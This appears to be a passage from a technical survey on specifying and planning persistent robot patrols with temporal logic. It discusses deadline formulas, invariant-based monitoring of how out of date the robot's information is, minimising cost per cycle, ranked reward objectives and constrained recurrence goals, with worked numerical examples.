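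When several robots share a charger, whether each one meets its deadline also depends on the others. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) considers programs that take turns and notes that promptness cannot in general be guaranteed if the scheduler can delay a program without limit. The paper therefore assumes bounded fairness, which limits how long a program may wait for its turn. Similarly, guaranteeing that every robot eventually gets the charger would not be enough to ensure that it meets its deadline.

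All these deadlines are measured in steps. If some moves take longer than others, as on the road network of Smith and colleagues, k steps can take very different amounts of time. Timed logics such as metric temporal logic attach clock times to the operators, so "eventually" can mean "within ten minutes". Not all tools for these logics can handle patrols, though. Smith and colleagues mention a method for routing vehicles under metric temporal logic that accepts only formulas whose operators apply directly to labels, which rules out nested operators such as "always eventually".

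### Monitoring how stale each area is

For many surveillance missions, what matters is how out of date the robot's information has become. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, divide the area into parts and give each part i an uncertainty level z_i. The level shrinks while the robot observes the part and grows otherwise:

$$z_i \to a\,z_i \;\text{ if the robot observes part } i, \qquad z_i \to b\,z_i \;\text{ if not}, \qquad a < 1 < b.$$

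The mission is to keep every level at or below a limit. In an example with one-second steps, the limit is 4 and the worst-case factors are a = 0.80 and b = 1.15. A part that starts at level 1 exceeds the limit after ten seconds without observation. If the robot returns when the level is 4 and looks for only one second, the level falls to 3.2 and exceeds the limit again two seconds after the robot leaves. The deadline for the next visit therefore depends on how thoroughly the robot looked last time, but F≤k sets the same deadline after a glance as after a long inspection.

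The monitor needs the robot's position and the uncertainty levels, but not access to the robot's navigation software. Before the mission, a program computes an invariant, a set of healthy states that the system should never leave. During the mission, the monitor raises an alert when the system leaves this set, ideally before any uncertainty level reaches its limit.

Computing one invariant for the whole area quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. With only two parts, it took 3,319 seconds, while computing a separate invariant for each part took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. Nenchev and Sotiriadis therefore check each part separately and call the system healthy if every part passes. They prove that this gives the same verdicts as the full invariant if the parts' uncertainties evolve independently and all the models use the same workspace, moves and bounds. Smoke from a forest fire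 would violate the independence assumption because it can raise uncertainty in several parts at once.

The proof depends on a questionable definition of the invariant, which requires the system to stay healthy whatever moves the robot makes. But the robot can always stay away from a part, and any level above zero will then eventually exceed its limit, so on a literal reading hardly any state is healthy. If the definition requires only that some sequence of moves keeps the system healthy, the invariant is useful but the equivalence fails. With the factors in the example, the robot must observe a part for about 39% of the time to stop that part's level from rising in the long run. It can do this for any one part, but not for three separate parts, which would take 116% of its time. A monitor that checks parts separately could therefore classify a mission with three such parts as healthy at the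 start, even though it is bound to fail.

Nenchev and Sotiriadis tested a four-wheeled robot in a ten-part laboratory labyrinth. During the runs they added small objects, which slowed the fall in uncertainty when the robot looked at a part. They then monitored a failing patrol, in which the robot loitered and neglected two parts. The monitor raised alerts for those parts before their uncertainty reached the limit, and raised no false alerts. Checking all ten parts took about 0.3 milliseconds per step. Three trials of each configuration gave similar results. This supports the claim that the monitor can warn early and needs little computation, but a few runs of several minutes are weak evidence about false alerts over months of patrolling. The monitor also relies on accurate measurements, so an attacker who falsifies them can hide a failing patrol.

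### Cost per surveillance cycle

A deadline only separates acceptable patrols from unacceptable ones. To choose among patrols that satisfy the formula, an engineer can minimise a cost. For their data-gathering car, Smith and colleagues minimise the longest time between uploads in the long run:

$$\limsup_{i \to \infty}\; \big(T(i+1) - T(i)\big), \quad \text{where } T(i) \text{ is the time of the } i\text{th upload.}$$

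The engineer then doesn't have to choose a deadline, because the planner finds the shortest one the car can keep once it has settled into its cycle. The cycle passes through an accepting state f of the product. For each f and each pair of upload states s₁ and s₂, the planner joins three paths: the shortest path from f to s₁, the path from s₁ to s₂ that minimizes the longest gap between uploads, and the shortest path from s₂ back to f. It keeps the cycle with the shortest maximum gap, counting the stretch from s₂ through f to s₁ as one gap.

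For the original mission, the longest gap between uploads was 3.6 minutes. The extra rule about one of the upload lots raised it by about ten seconds, to 3.77 minutes.

If moves can fail, the longest gap between visits may have no upper limit, so an average is more useful. Svoreňová and colleagues minimise the expected cost per surveillance cycle, where a cycle ends at each visit to a chosen place. In their base-and-job mission, a cycle ends at each job. A policy from an earlier method, which returns to the base after every job, has an expected cost of 50.5 per job, compared with the lowest achievable cost of 40.5.

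The optimal policy lowers the cost per job by reporting less often. The formula allows any number of jobs between reports, and the lowest-cost way of doing jobs leaves out the base. In round i, the robot first returns to the base, which takes four steps in every round after the first, and then does at least 50i jobs before it reports again. In round 100, it does at least 5,000. As the rounds grow longer, the extra cost of each report is spread over more jobs and shrinks towards zero per job. Minimising cost therefore produces the growing gaps between reports that GF base permits. The policy also needs unlimited memory, because the robot has to count to ever higher numbers.

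In practice, the robot can avoid most of this by ending a round as soon as its average cost in that round is within 2/i of the optimum. In five simulations of 100 rounds each, the median round with this shortcut had only 14 jobs, and the average cost was 40.56. An owner would lose almost nothing, but some rounds were much longer than the median, and the rule doesn't guarantee a limit on their length. If the owner needs a report at least once every 20 jobs, that requirement belongs in the formula.

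### Rewards ranked below the patrol

Rewards can also express preferences unrelated to cycles. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, combine a reward machine with a Büchi automaton. A policy must first maximise the probability of satisfying the recurrence goal, and the discounted reward is used only to choose among policies that do so.

In one example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs across the path between A and B. The robot can avoid it by going from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which opens a shorter loop but disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the robot earns a reward for each completed round, the benefit of the shorter loop can outweigh the risk, and trying the repair then maximizes the discounted reward.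 When Hahn and colleagues made endless rounds the first priority, Q-learning found a patrol that avoids the wire. In another example, the robot must deliver mail and coffee, and a lower-priority reward encourages it to collect the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

Their training method uses two copies of the product. In the first copy the robot collects ordinary rewards, and at each step it moves to the second copy with probability 1 − λ, which has the same effect as discounting by λ. In the second copy the ordinary rewards stop, and the robot can earn only a large reward f by making accepting transitions, under the earlier scheme with a random end. To keep the patrol in first place, f has to exceed roughly

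$$\frac{\text{largest possible difference in ordinary reward}}{\text{gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities}}.$$

If trying the repair is the next-best option, the gap is 0.2, so f must be above about 50 to outweigh a possible difference of 10 in ordinary reward. This makes f another parameter whose safe value depends on the unknown environment. In tests on nine models with 6 to 1,254 product states, Hahn and colleagues found that the learned values matched the exact solutions.

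When objectives are ranked, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent chooses a or b at every step and earns 1 for each a and nothing for b, while its first priority is GF b. Always choosing a would earn the highest possible discounted total, 1/(1 − λ), but would violate GF b. Any policy that satisfies GF b must choose b at some step n, and so loses λⁿ. Delaying its choices of b reduces the loss, so for every policy there is a better one that waits longer. With λ = 0.99, an agent that chooses a for 459 steps and b for ever after earns about 99. Waiting longer brings the total closer to 100, but no policy that satisfies GF b reaches it.

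A discounted reward encourages the agent to put off the patrol. Hahn and colleagues accept a policy whose reward is within any chosen ε of the limit. The agent can achieve this by collecting rewards until the remaining ones are negligible and then starting to patrol.

When an average reward is the second priority, a best policy does exist, but it may need ever-growing gaps between visits, as in the earlier example with a side reward. Kazemi and colleagues obtain one by letting β, the probability of starting a test of the patrol at each step, fall towards 0, which it must do slowly. If β is 1/i at step i, tests keep occurring forever but take up a vanishing share of the time. But if β halves at every step, the tests eventually stop with probability 1, and the visits may stop too.

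Adding a deadline removes the incentive to delay indefinitely. If the agent must choose b at least once in every ten steps, the best policy is to choose a nine times, then b, and repeat. This policy earns a discounted total of about 90.4 with λ = 0.99, or an average of 0.9 per step, and needs only a counter. In this example, the deadline reduces the reward slightly but ensures that a best policy exists and that the agent patrols regularly.

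### Servicing and charging

Two recurring tasks can also compete with each other. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, describe an agent that should keep servicing a set of locations while having at least a required probability of repeatedly returning to its charger:

$$\max_\pi\; \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{GF service}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{GF charger}) \geq q.$$

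This differs from maximising the probability of GF service ∧ GF charger, because the two goals may hold on different runs. If a coin toss sends the robot either to service for ever or to charge for ever, each goal holds with probability one half, but the probability that both hold is zero.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with the service area on one side and the charger on the other, and returns to the junction after each trip. If it makes the same choice every time, it visits only one of the two places. If it picks one of these fixed policies at random at the start, then with q = 0.9 it must pick the charger with probability at least 90%, which leaves at most a 10% chance of endless service. A robot that alternates achieves both goals with probability 1, using one bit of memory to record which place it visited last.

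A robot without memory can also achieve both goals by tossing a coin at every return to the junction. But it will eventually make more service trips in a row than its battery can handle, whatever the battery's capacity. If an empty battery stops the robot, the model has to include the battery level, or the mission needs a deadline for charging. Alternating between service and charging meets such a deadline as long as the battery lasts for one round.

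Average rewards would not show the need for the bit. If each trip takes two steps, a robot that alternates between the two places spends a quarter of its steps in each. A robot that tosses a coin once and then always goes to the same place has the same expected shares, but it achieves only one of its two recurring goals.

Other problems require a random choice at the start. Suppose the robot is at a charger, where it can stay for ever, and can leave only by a one-way ramp. The ramp leads to a service area with its own charger with probability one half, and otherwise the robot falls into a ditch. Let w be the probability that the robot ever takes the ramp. The robot services for ever with probability w/2 and keeps charging with probability 1 − w/2. If it must keep charging with probability at least q = 0.9, the best choice is w = 0.2, which gives a 10% chance of endless service.

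No policy based only on the current state can achieve w = 0.2. As in the earlier example with home and away, w = 1 if the robot has any positive probability of leaving at each step, and w = 0 if that probability is zero. The robot instead has to choose at random once, before it starts, with a 20% chance of leaving and an 80% chance of staying for good.

Wagner and colleagues prove that these two devices are always enough for one goal and one constraint. If at least one policy meets the constraint, some optimal policy chooses randomly between two policies once, at the start. Each of the two can either choose actions at random based on the current state, or choose them deterministically using the current state and one bit of memory.

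The proof merges end components as their learning method does, except that "stay" now leads to one of four outcomes: endless service, endless charging, both or neither. Each fixed plan in this smaller problem gives a pair of probabilities, one for service and one for charging. The pairs that the robot can achieve by mixing plans form a polygon, and each corner is the pair for a fixed plan. If the best point that meets the constraint isn't a corner, it lies on an edge, and the robot can achieve it by choosing randomly between the plans at the edge's two ends. In the ramp example, the ends are (0, 1) for staying and (0.5, 0.5) for leaving, and staying with probability 0.8 and leaving with probability 0.2 gives (0.1, 0.9). Once the robot has committed to a component, it can use randomness or the extra bit to keep visiting both places.

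Such a policy may suit a fleet better than a single robot. Out of 100 robots at the top of separate ramps, about 20 would leave, of which 10 would service for ever and 10 would end up in a ditch. The owner of a single robot would face an 80% chance that it charges for ever and does no work. Wagner and colleagues leave problems with several constraints to future work.
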